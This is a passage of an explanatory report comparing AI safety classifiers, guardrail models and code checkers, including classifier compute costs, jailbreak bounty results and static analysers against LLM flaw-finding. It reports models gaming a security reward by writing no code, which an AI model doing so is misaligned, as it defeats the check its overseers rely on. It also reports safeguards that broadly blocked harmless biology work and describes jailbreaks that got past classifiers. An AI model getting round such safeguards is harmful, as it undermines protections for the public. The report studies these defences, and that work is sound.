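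Later testing showed that judging requests and answers separately left gaps. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

They first added a classifier that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the strong one. It screened all the traffic and passed on about 10% to the strong classifier. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore used as much compute as 33 runs of the strong classifier, and the second stage added another 10. The first stage made up about 77% of the total, so most of the remaining savings could come from it.

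The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the system then combines both scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

| System | Computing cost, old system = 100 | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
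|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A "serious weakness" here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The saving in compute is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1%, down from 23.7%. It also describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. The researchers rebuilt the old design for this study and it refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is just under a third. The final version refuses more than either of the intermediate ones.

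Even with a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals could be mistakes. At that rate, a system refuses 500 of every million exchanges. If ten of the million were dangerous and the system caught them all, its precision, or the share of refusals that were correct, would be 2%. Anthropic doesn't publish the true number of dangerous requests, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual precision.

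The evidence on resistance to attack is weaker than the table suggests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old pair. If the final version were no better than the old pair, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers would still have found at most one weakness about 12% of the time. The final version is likely an improvement, but one discovery more or less would change the ranking.

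Paid volunteers may also poorly represent serious attackers. None of them found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for it, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. They report no such success against the final version.

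A second check seems to add more when it uses a different kind of information from the first, even if both learned from the same examples. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe and the classifier shared fewer errors. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

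### A much wider policy in the latest models

Those low refusal rates came from classifiers with a narrow target. Anthropic deliberately blocked more broadly when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, covering almost all biology questions, because it judged that the model could give someone trying to make a weapon help they couldn't get elsewhere. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, which was milder than a refusal but still meant that users didn't get an answer from the model they had chosen.

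In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through harmless tasks and that the blocking became a running joke. In August, after several weeks of rewriting the policy and retraining the classifier, Anthropic said it had reduced these interruptions by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and lab results now get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so professional biologists gained little.

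Anthropic did not say what share of harmless biology questions it had been blocking, or what share it still blocks. It also gave no catch rate for the new version, saying only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% figure shows that users met far fewer interruptions, but not how much protection the company gave up, if any. It also shows how much the false alarm rate depends on the policy, because a policy that bars all of biology will block biologists' harmless questions almost regardless of the type of classifier.

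In its September 2026 system card, a document on a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1 still blocked more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but that does not rule out less serious ones.

### A comparison of guardrail models

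Most developers use classifiers that others have trained rather than building their own. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared 15 models in 2026, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard. The testing firm did the work "in partnership with NVIDIA", which made four of the 15 models. The firm says its analysis was independent, and it published the instructions it gave each model so that others can check the setup. Good results for NVIDIA still warrant some caution.

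Each model labeled the same 7,232 prompts as safe or unsafe. The prompts came from three public collections: WildGuardTest, which mixes prompts written by people and by machines; ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot; and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Some models caught more unsafe prompts but blocked more harmless ones, and others did the reverse. Artificial Analysis concluded that no single model is best for every product.

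Its headline score, F1, combines precision *P* and catch rate *R* in the formula 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Precision depends on the base rate, the share of prompts that are unsafe, so F1 does too. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It would score 0.70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are unsafe, and 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% are. Averaging the three scores weights each collection equally, but the average doesn't predict how often a warning will be right in a particular product. The separate catch and false-alarm rates are more useful.

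The comparison is also weak evidence about misuse by experts. It tested the models only on users' prompts, not on the answers, although an innocent-looking request can produce a harmful answer. The collections date from 2023 and 2024, so developers may have trained their models on them, and the research institute that made WildGuardTest also made one of the models. Most importantly, the prompts were fixed, so nobody revised a prompt after seeing a model's verdict.

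### How each kind stands up to an opponent who adapts

Anyone can read a published control list and work out what it covers, which helps people find mistakes. For example, *Lists of chemical warfare agents and precursors from international nonproliferation frameworks* reports a discrepancy found while adding structures to three lists, in an entry covering the defoliant Agent Orange, and proposes a correction. The drawback is that opponents can also work out what a list covers.

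A classifier's policy is also readable, but it describes only what the classifier should do. Finding out what it actually does requires testing, and Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their system for security. Secrecy makes attacks harder, but it also leaves outsiders dependent on the company's account of how well the system performs. Nearly all the results above come from Anthropic. One advantage over a published list is that a company running its own classifier can watch for users who repeatedly trigger it.

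Gaps in a treaty take a long time to close. In November 2019, member states approved the addition of new chemicals to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Those six months came on top of the time it took to reach agreement. A company can update its own list faster, because adding a structure to a database takes little work once a chemist has identified it. Adding one chemical blocks it under all its names without affecting any others. An entry for a whole family of chemicals may already cover a new member when someone invents it.

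In June 2026, Anthropic took about two weeks to close a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get blocked cybersecurity help from the model. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company was under intense pressure to restore its best model, so a less urgent repair might take longer. The gap was also minor, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

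The 99% applies only to the technique in the report. A list entry for a chemical family covers every future member by definition, but a classifier has no equivalent, so developers can only train it on varied examples and hope it generalizes. Retraining can also change verdicts on requests unrelated to the gap. In this case, the retrained classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often.

The cost of repair therefore falls differently for the two kinds of check. Governments pay to negotiate and maintain the official lists, and Canada's foreign ministry funded the compliance prototype. Businesses can pay a supplier to keep up with the changes, as with Chemaxon's *Compliance Checker*, commercial software that screens structures against a continuously updated set of regulations. Exporters face delays when false alarms lead customs officers to hold their shipments.

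With a classifier, the developer pays for retraining, computing and bounties, but much of the burden falls on users with legitimate work in the blocked field. They may not know that a repair to the classifier caused a refusal, and they can't inspect or correct the rule themselves.

For some of these users, Anthropic now checks the customer as well as the request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Fable has the strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This allow-list of customers adds evidence about purpose that a chemical's structure or a question's wording can't provide. The safeguard also depends on the vetting, because an approved organization may have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

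## Checking code as a model writes it

A model can also give a user with honest aims a program that works but has a security hole. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 173 programming tasks to six models that anyone can download, then ran attacks against the resulting programs. Between 13% and 61% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model and on which of two benchmarks was used. Both benchmarks concentrate on tasks where security mistakes are easy to make, so the share is probably lower in ordinary work.

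Code has a strict grammar, so fixed rules suit it better than they suit a recipe or a medical conversation. A checker can find every function call in a file without guessing what the author meant, but deciding whether a particular call is dangerous is harder.

### How CodeShield screens a reply

Meta's *CodeShield* describes a static analyser that checks a language model's code before a user or an agent receives it. The analyser covers eight programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue with 943 entries. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) describe the underlying rules in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*. The rules cover a small fraction of the catalogue, but the team aimed to cover the ten most relevant patterns in each language.

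The first of CodeShield's two layers uses lightweight pattern matching and takes less than 100 milliseconds. If it finds something suspicious, a second layer analyses the code more thoroughly, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's own products, about 90% of inputs need only the first layer. The figure was over 98% in 2024, according to PyPI's *CodeShield*, the tool's page on the public registry of Python packages. Meta gives no reason for the change.

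Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial* shows the simplest kind of catch. A model has written a function for storing passwords, which includes this line:

```
hash_object = hashlib.md5(password.encode())
```

A hash function turns a password into a string that a website can store in its place. MD5, an old hash function, is very fast, so a thief who steals the stored strings can test huge numbers of guesses. A pattern can detect it from the name `hashlib.md5` alone, and three rules flag the line. Each rates it as a "warning", but the scanner blocks the reply. A stray bracket would stop the function from running, but the scanner still flags it. This is useful because models often produce fragments of code.

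The same pattern would match MD5 in a program that looks for duplicate photos, where it does no harm. Other flaws depend even more on the surrounding code. *Cybersecurity for Agents* gives the example of a program that builds a database query by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE '" + domain + "'"
```

If `domain` comes from a web form, an attacker can type a quotation mark followed by database commands, which the database may run. If an earlier line sets `domain` to a fixed value, the query is safe. To tell these cases apart, a checker has to trace the value to its origin, which may be in another file. A rule that flags every joined query will raise false alarms, while one that must find the origin first will miss cases where the model wrote only the query. Kavian, Pourhashem Kallehbasti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Security Guard for Code*, point out that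 a snippet with no flaw of its own can still create a risk once a developer adds it to a larger program.

### What happens after a flag

A developer can set CodeShield to block the code or to show it with a warning. When an agent is writing the code, the scanner can hold it back until the agent has fixed it and the new version passes.

That loop works only if the rules are right. Han and colleagues altered rules to flag harmless code, then tested them on 15 tasks that two models had solved securely. When the warning came after the model had finished, the share of programs that no longer worked rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, and the models generated roughly three to four times as much text. In a check of five tasks, the models accepted the false warning 75% of the time and tried to remove the harmless code.

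Han and colleagues' own system scans each statement as the model drafts it and inserts any warning into the model's reasoning. This reduced the damage from false alarms to at most 4 points, and in 45% of the cases they checked, the model rejected the warning outright. Scanning added no more than 3.2% to the time any model took. But the method needs access to the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI and Google don't provide.

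### Where the accuracy figures come from

The figures quoted for CodeShield are a precision of 96% and a catch rate of 79%. Bhatt and colleagues published the same figures in December 2023, before CodeShield's release, for the rule library it is built on. They labeled 50 pieces of model-written code per language by hand as secure or insecure, then compared the labels with the library's results.

The 79% is probably too high for code in general. To create the test tasks, the researchers ran their rules on open-source code, took the places where a rule fired, and asked models to write similar code. The test therefore concentrates on flaws that the rules already cover, and weaknesses with no rule would rarely come up and be counted as misses.

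The precision also depends on how common insecure code is. The rules flagged insecure code in about 30% of the test cases. If the hand-labeled sample had a similar share of insecure code, the false alarm rate was about 2%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 69% if only 5% of the code were insecure.

Bhatt and colleagues chart the results for each language but discuss only the overall figures. Han and colleagues show more clearly how much the language matters, though for a different set of rules. They ran the official security rules for Semgrep, a widely used static analyser that CodeShield also uses, on 2,878 samples, half of them vulnerable.

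| Language | Official rules | Vulnerable samples caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 425 | 67.7% | 84.1% |
| JavaScript | 252 | 10.3% | 40.4% |
| Java | 132 | 10.5% | 82.8% |
| C | 17 | 26.0% | 61.5% |

The 17 rules for C caught a larger share of flaws than the 252 for JavaScript, so the number of rules is a poor guide to coverage. The official collection had no default security rules for C++. The analyser missed some flaws because it struggled to parse incomplete code. In Python, it caught 79% of the flaws in complete programs but 39% in fragments. The vulnerable samples also came from Meta's benchmark, so the low scores partly reflect differences between the practices that Semgrep's and Meta's rules target.

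### Different rules, different verdicts

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, ran two established analysers, Amazon's CodeGuru and GitHub's CodeQL, on the same answers from four models.

| Model | Flagged by CodeQL | Flagged by CodeGuru |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.1% | 5.9% |

The analysers' totals are close for three of the models, but they found largely different things. CodeQL's most frequent finding was an unused variable, which is untidy rather than dangerous. CodeGuru's most frequent findings were weak cryptography, commands that an attacker could hijack, and unclosed files. In one of o4-mini's programs, CodeQL flagged a harmless variable while CodeGuru flagged an unclosed file.

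Liu and colleagues conclude that CodeGuru is the better analyser, because it found 11 of the 25 types on a list of the most dangerous weaknesses and CodeQL found 4. But they had no independent record of which answers were insecure, and they had already chosen CodeGuru to train and score their own model. One of the misses they count against CodeQL is also debatable. CodeQL passed a line that used SHA-1, another outdated hash function, but the user had asked for SHA-1 by name to build a labeled key, and whether that is unsafe depends on what the key protects.

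The percentages in this comparison need care because they differ from the paper's main results, in which 32% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers to the same benchmark were rated insecure. The comparison must have used a different subset or way of counting.

A model can also learn to satisfy an analyser without becoming equally good at writing secure software. Liu and colleagues rewarded their model for code that CodeGuru passed, and found that models soon learned to write no code, which always counted as secure. They changed the reward to prevent this. After training, the share of secure answers rose from 29% to 95% on a benchmark scored by CodeQL, but only from 40% to 48% on one that also runs the programs to check whether they work and withstand attack. The second test is stricter, but closer to what a user needs.

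Rules written for specific coding tasks work very well on those tasks but don't carry over to others. On 888 working programs, 324 of them insecure, Semgrep's official rules caught 36.7% of the insecure ones with a precision of 59.8%. Han and colleagues then had a language model write new rules from examples of insecure code, and these caught 99.7% with a precision of 98.2%. When they wrote the rules from half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, the catch rate was 7.0%, because the rules matched the particular programs they were written from rather than the underlying weaknesses.

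### Checking that a package exists

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that a developer downloads from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Checking whether a name is in the registry is a simple database lookup that needs no judgment about the code.

Spracklen and colleagues ran the original large study, which covered 576,000 code samples from 16 models released by mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models.

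| Model | Named packages that didn't exist |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

The open model, DeepSeek, now matches the commercial ones, but the best result is no better than the best from 2024, 3.59%. These models were not the strongest available even in early 2026, and they worked without tools. An agent that can search the registry should invent fewer names.

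Even this lookup can go wrong, because the name in a Python program's import statement can differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, programs import PyYAML as `yaml`. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted such names as invented and used package lists from 2025 that were already out of date. Correcting these and smaller errors lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. A checker with the same faults would flag correct code.

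### When someone registers the invented name

Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore ask models for code, collect the package names they invent and upload malware under those names. This is called slopsquatting. Churilov estimates that a sweep like his costs about $1,160 in model fees. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. The existence check would not catch the package, because it is in the registry.

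This has happened, though rarely. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

The problem may be larger with small models that run on a user's own computer. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names such models invented already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality packages registered to occupy the name. Churilov's rates exclude such packages because he counts a name as invented only if it was missing from the registry when the model produced it. So a low rate of missing packages doesn't mean that the packages that do exist are the ones the user needs.

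A safer checker needs further facts about each package:

| Fact | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Creation date | A package that appeared recently, perhaps after models began inventing its name | It flags genuine new packages, and attackers can wait |
| Publisher | A package from someone other than the expected organization | The checker must know whom to expect |
| Malware records | A package that someone has already reported | New malware has no record |
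| Similar names | A lookalike of an established package | Many legitimate names are also close to others |

A package's publisher is the strongest evidence where the registry restricts who can publish under a name. On npm, an organization can own a name prefix, and outsiders can't publish under it. Four of the 104 shared names had such a prefix, so an attacker couldn't use them.

A check for similar names needs a tight threshold. Of the 104 names, 54 were one character away from a real package. Allowing two changes raised the count to 81, but the two registries hold about 5 million names, so a match that loose could easily be a coincidence.

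A company can avoid much of this guesswork with an allow-list of packages that its staff have reviewed. The drawback, as with the supermarket's food list, is that developers must wait for someone to approve any new package.

### Who maintains the rules

The registries add an entry automatically with each upload, but their security staff still have to remove malware and block risky names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of invented names, its staff replied that existing restrictions allowed anyone to register 41 of them.

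CodeShield's upkeep is harder to follow. The piwheels page *codeshield* lists only two releases of the standalone package, on April 18 and 19, 2024. Meta has since moved the tool into LlamaFirewall, a larger set of safeguards for AI agents, so a developer who still uses the old package may be running rules from 2024. Meta said the tool covered about 50 weakness types in 2023 and "over 50" in its later documentation. This suggests slow growth, but Meta may have improved individual rules without adding types.

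In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) say that any developer who can write a text pattern can add a scanner. This lets a company respond to a new flaw within hours, but the company has to test and maintain the scanners it adds.

Rules can also stop working because the code they check changes. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran unchanged analysers on a decade of C and C++ projects. Semgrep parsed the 2019 versions of Varnish, a web server program, without problems, but could only partly parse the 2020 versions. All 20,000 Semgrep runs in the study reported success, including 113 that scanned no files. A developer who relies on that status would treat unscanned code as clean. The checker should report how much code it scanned and hold back any code it couldn't parse.

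## Static analysers and language models searching for the same flaws

An analyser that parses every file still has to determine whether a suspicious line can do harm. That often depends on whether an outsider can still control a value when it reaches a dangerous operation. Analysers trace the value through the program by fixed rules, while language models reason about the code roughly as a security researcher would. Several tests since 2025 have compared the two methods or combined them.

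### How an analyser traces untrusted input

Data-flow analysis traces data through a program, starting from a list of sources and a list of sinks. Sources are the places where outside data enters the program, such as a web form. Sinks are operations that an attacker could exploit by controlling the data they receive, such as a database query or a system command.

The analyser marks every value from a source as tainted. If the program copies a tainted value, joins it to other text or passes it to a function, the result is tainted too. The analyser removes the mark when the value goes through a sanitiser, a function that makes data harmless. If a tainted value reaches a sink, the analyser reports the path it took. Somebody has to maintain the lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers, and the analyser can miss an attack that starts from a source missing from them.

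Because the analyser never runs the program, it also has to approximate. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example from a public set of Java test programs. In shortened form, it stores two values in a map, a container that keeps each value under its own key:

```
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");
map.put("keyB", param);
bar = map.get("keyA");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
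```

The value `param` comes from the user's request, and the last line runs a system command. The program retrieves the fixed text under `keyA`, so an attacker can't affect the command. CodeQL and Semgrep both raise an alarm anyway, because they don't track which key holds the tainted value. More precise tracking would avoid the false alarm, but it takes too much computation on programs with millions of lines.

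### A check in the wrong place

Even correct tracing can leave the main question unanswered, and OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) argues that this is true of the hardest flaws. SAST, or static application security testing, is the industry's name for what static analysers do, and Codex Security is an AI agent that searches a customer's code for security holes.

In OpenAI's example, a website receives an address to which it should redirect the user. It checks the address against a pattern of permitted addresses, decodes it and then redirects the browser. Decoding replaces codes with the characters they represent, so `%2F` becomes a slash. Suppose the site wants to redirect only to its own pages, and therefore requires a slash followed by anything except another slash:

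```
if re.match(r"/[^/]", redirect_url):
    redirect(unquote(redirect_url))
```

An attacker submits `/%2Fattacker.example`. The second character is a percent sign, so the address passes the check. Decoding then turns it into `//attacker.example`, and browsers treat an address with two leading slashes as a link to a different website. Someone who clicks a link to a site they trust ends up on the attacker's page.

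An analyser can trace the address from the request to the redirect and detect the check, but it usually can't determine whether the check still holds after the decoding. If its rules treat the check as a sanitiser, it will pass this program. If they ignore the check, it will flag this program, but also one that decodes first and checks afterwards, even though that program would have blocked this address.

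Someone could write a rule that looks for decoding after a check, but the mistake takes many other forms. Express, a popular web framework, had a flaw of this type. Malformed addresses could get past common allow-lists because the way Express encoded a redirect address did not match the way other software interpreted it.

Some flaws have no dangerous path to trace. If a website shows an invoice to anyone who types its number, the number is harmless, but the code doesn't check who is asking.

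### Why OpenAI's agent starts without an analyser's report

An obvious compromise would be to give the agent an analyser's findings and have it investigate further. OpenAI gives three reasons for not doing so:

- The findings show where a tool has already looked, so the agent may concentrate on the same places and neglect the rest of the code.
- They contain assumptions, for example that a certain sanitiser works, which can reduce an open investigation to a choice between confirming and dismissing.
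- They make it hard to tell what the agent discovered by itself, which OpenAI needs to know in order to improve it.

The last reason matters much more to OpenAI than to its customers, who want the flaw found by whatever means. The other two are plausible, but OpenAI's post doesn't include a test of the agent with and without an analyser's report. According to VentureBeat, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million code changes during its trial period and reported 792 critical findings. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* relays that developers using Anthropic's competing scanner found over 500 flaws that experts had missed, some for decades. These counts show that models can find important flaws, but nobody can calculate a catch rate without knowing how many flaws the code contained.

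OpenAI says in its post that "SAST tools are still very important" and recommends these analysers for enforcing coding standards and catching known patterns and simple paths from source to sink. Semgrep, which makes the analyser of the same name, has quoted that statement in its own defense.

Semgrep has a stronger reply in a June 2026 test, *3.5x more true positives*, which compares four ways of using a model on open-source programs whose flaws the company's researchers had already catalogued.

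| Set-up | Precision | Catch rate | Cost per real flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with detailed instructions | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner, with Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep's combined product with Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

Semgrep's product first uses fixed program analysis to list where requests enter the program and where dangerous operations happen, then gives these places to the model one at a time. According to Semgrep, models judge individual places well but miss up to 90% of entry points when they have to find them unaided. This would explain why the list more than triples the catch rate but barely changes precision.

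The result contradicts OpenAI less than it seems to. OpenAI objected to starting from a list of findings, whereas Semgrep's list contains only places to look, with no verdicts for the model to confirm or dismiss. The list could still narrow the search, since the model may never examine a flaw outside those places.

Semgrep sells the winning product and built the benchmark, and its article doesn't state how many flaws the benchmark contains. The size of the advantage also depends on the instructions given to the other models. In earlier runs, Semgrep's product caught seven to eight times as many flaws as the model alone, but the gap shrank after Semgrep wrote better instructions that roughly doubled the models' catch rate. Even the best set-up missed more than half of the flaws, and the table doesn't include results for Semgrep's rules without a model.

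Language models may have reached precision of about 70% only recently. In 2025, two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, searched 11 large Python web applications for flaws. DZone reports that they produced over 400 findings, and that researchers who reviewed them by hand confirmed only 14% of Claude Code's and 18% of Codex's. The two tests used different programs, so better models don't explain all of the difference.

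Veracode, another company that makes analysers, proposes in *Managing LLM Code Security at Scale with Hybrid SAST* that rules handle well-known types of flaw, because auditors want reproducible results, and that models look for problems such as missing authorization checks. As its best evidence, Veracode cites the Government of Alberta, which scanned 466 million lines of code by having a rules engine flag known patterns and Claude review the flags. That is close to the arrangement OpenAI rejected. It evidently works at a large scale, but the example doesn't show how many flaws the rules engine never flagged for Claude.

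### Two head-to-head tests

The most direct comparison is Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*. They prepared ten small projects in the programming language C#, containing 63 flaws such as database injection, passwords written into the code and outdated packages. Three analysers with their default settings and three language models then searched each project. Adding up the results for the ten projects gives these totals:

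| Tool | Real flaws found, of 63 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| CodeQL | 21 | 5 | 81% |
| Snyk Code | 42 | 15 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 19 | 74% |
| Mistral Large | 48 | 13 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 | 18 | 74% |

The models clearly found more flaws, but the paper's headline scores make the gap look wider than these totals do. Those scores average F1, which combines precision and catch rate, over the ten projects, so a project with one flaw counts as much as a project with 13. Snyk Code averages 0.55 and GPT-4.1 averages 0.80. When F1 is calculated from the totals, Snyk Code scores 0.70 and GPT-4.1 still scores 0.80. Snyk Code, the best of the three static tools, also uses machine learning, so it is not purely rule-based.

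The projects were tiny, with three to ten files and at most about 5,300 characters, or two to three pages of text. A model could read a whole project at once, so the test removed the need to find the places worth examining, which was the task models did worst in Semgrep's benchmark.

A lookup would prevent some of the models' mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large reported packages as outdated although the projects used the latest versions, presumably because those versions came out after the models' training. The models also named the right file but the wrong lines every time, which Gnieciak and Szandala chose not to count as an error. A developer can probably find the flaw anyway, but a program that blocks or repairs a specific line could not rely on such a report.

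*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on full-size programs. These were four plugins, or add-ons, for the website software WordPress, with between 12,000 and 352,000 lines of code. Each had one publicly known flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Six models each searched every plugin three times with each of five sets of instructions, or 60 searches per model.

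| Model | Searches that found the known flaw |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% |

One of the four plugins had a flaw that no model ever found, so no model could score above 75%. The free edition of Semgrep found none of the four flaws. Neef and colleagues ran it with three public rule sets, `p/php`, `p/security-audit` and `p/wordpress`, and note that custom or more advanced rules might have done better. The result therefore applies to those rule sets, not to data-flow analysis in general.

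Four flaws are far too few for a reliable detection rate. Replacing one plugin with an easier or harder one could move every score by up to 25 percentage points, and running hundreds of searches doesn't reduce this problem because they repeat the same four tasks. Two of the five sets of instructions also told the model which type of flaw to look for. The models produced over 1,600 findings and Semgrep produced 19, but nobody checked whether the findings that didn't match the four flaws were real, so the test doesn't measure their precision.

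The models were inconsistent. Gemini got the same result in all three repeats for 95% of the combinations of plugin and instructions, but the two Qwen models did so for only 50%. Running a model several times can therefore uncover more flaws, but it can also produce more findings to check.

The flaw that every model missed is very similar to OpenAI's example. The plugin escapes text from a visitor's comment, so that characters that could start a script become harmless codes. It then rearranges the escaped text, which lets an attacker's script back in. Models that examined the line judged it safe because the text had been escaped. An analyser that treats every check as a sanitiser makes the same mistake.

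The test covered only one flaw, which affects only sites that have turned on an optional setting, and some models may have disregarded it for that reason. The test also didn't include Codex Security. But OpenAI's case for an agent depends on models recognizing when a later step makes a defense ineffective, and six models failed to do so here in 90 attempts.

### Models that filter an analyser's alarms

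Developers start to ignore an analyser that raises too many false alarms, much as doctors override drug alerts. Two studies published in 2026 kept the analysers and used a language model to decide which alarms to dismiss.

Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL, Semgrep, SonarQube and Joern with default rules on the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a flaw and 1,325 do not. Of the safe programs, 98.3% were flagged by at least one of the four analysers, and more than half were flagged by all three of CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube. Requiring these three to agree would therefore have left most of the false alarms.

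The best filter was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, working through SWE-agent, software that lets a model open files and run commands. It reduced the share of safe programs still flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%, at a cost of about $0.15 per program. But it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it examined, or 22%. The losses were very uneven:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Script injection into web pages | 0.4% |
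| Database injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie sent without encryption | 50.0% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The model was good at judging whether an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, but it often dismissed weak cryptography as bad practice that nobody could exploit. A fixed rule can detect many of these cryptographic flaws from a function's name alone, as CodeShield does with MD5, so the filter was discarding some of the flaws that analysers find most easily. A team could avoid most of these losses by letting the model filter only injection alarms and sending cryptography alarms straight to a person.

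Xiong and Zhang also tried the filters on 50 CodeQL alarms from real Java projects. GPT-5, run in an agent framework called OpenHands, removed the most false alarms (93.3%), but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws, too many for an automatic filter. DeepSeek's model in the same framework dismissed no real flaws but removed only 39% of the false alarms.

Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent did much better on 50 alarms from recent C and C++ programs, removing 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissing one of 28 real flaws. Its ability to investigate seems to have mattered more than the amount of code it received. When Xiong and Zhang gave the model the same files all at once and didn't let it explore, it identified only 36% of the false alarms. All these rates are rough because there were so few alarms.

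*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 433 alarms from the advertising software of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Tencent's own analyser had raised the alarms for three types of bug that can crash a program, such as dividing by zero. Company reviewers had judged 328 of the alarms false and 105 real.

Simply asking a model about each alarm removed 26% to 52% of the false ones. The best method, which some of the same researchers had developed, uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the bug, then asks the model whether they can all be true at once. This removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept 75% to 88% of the 105 real bugs, losing about 13 to 26 of them.

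The method cost between $0.0025 and $0.12 per alarm, while a person needs 10 to 20 minutes to review each one. Filtering all 433 alarms with the most expensive model would cost about $52, while reviewing them by hand would take 72 to 144 hours.

However, even the best version fell short of the 90% catch rate that Du and colleagues say companies expect. At Tencent, a second reviewer already rechecks every alarm that the first dismisses, so Du and colleagues suggest that a model could replace one of the two rounds. A person could then still catch real bugs that the model dismissed. The model's explanations also reduce the time a person needs per alarm from about 10 minutes to 3.

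A filter that runs after the analyser can't recover flaws the analyser missed. Semgrep's combined product partly avoids this limitation by having the model examine code that no rule has flagged as dangerous.

### Testing a suspicion by running the code

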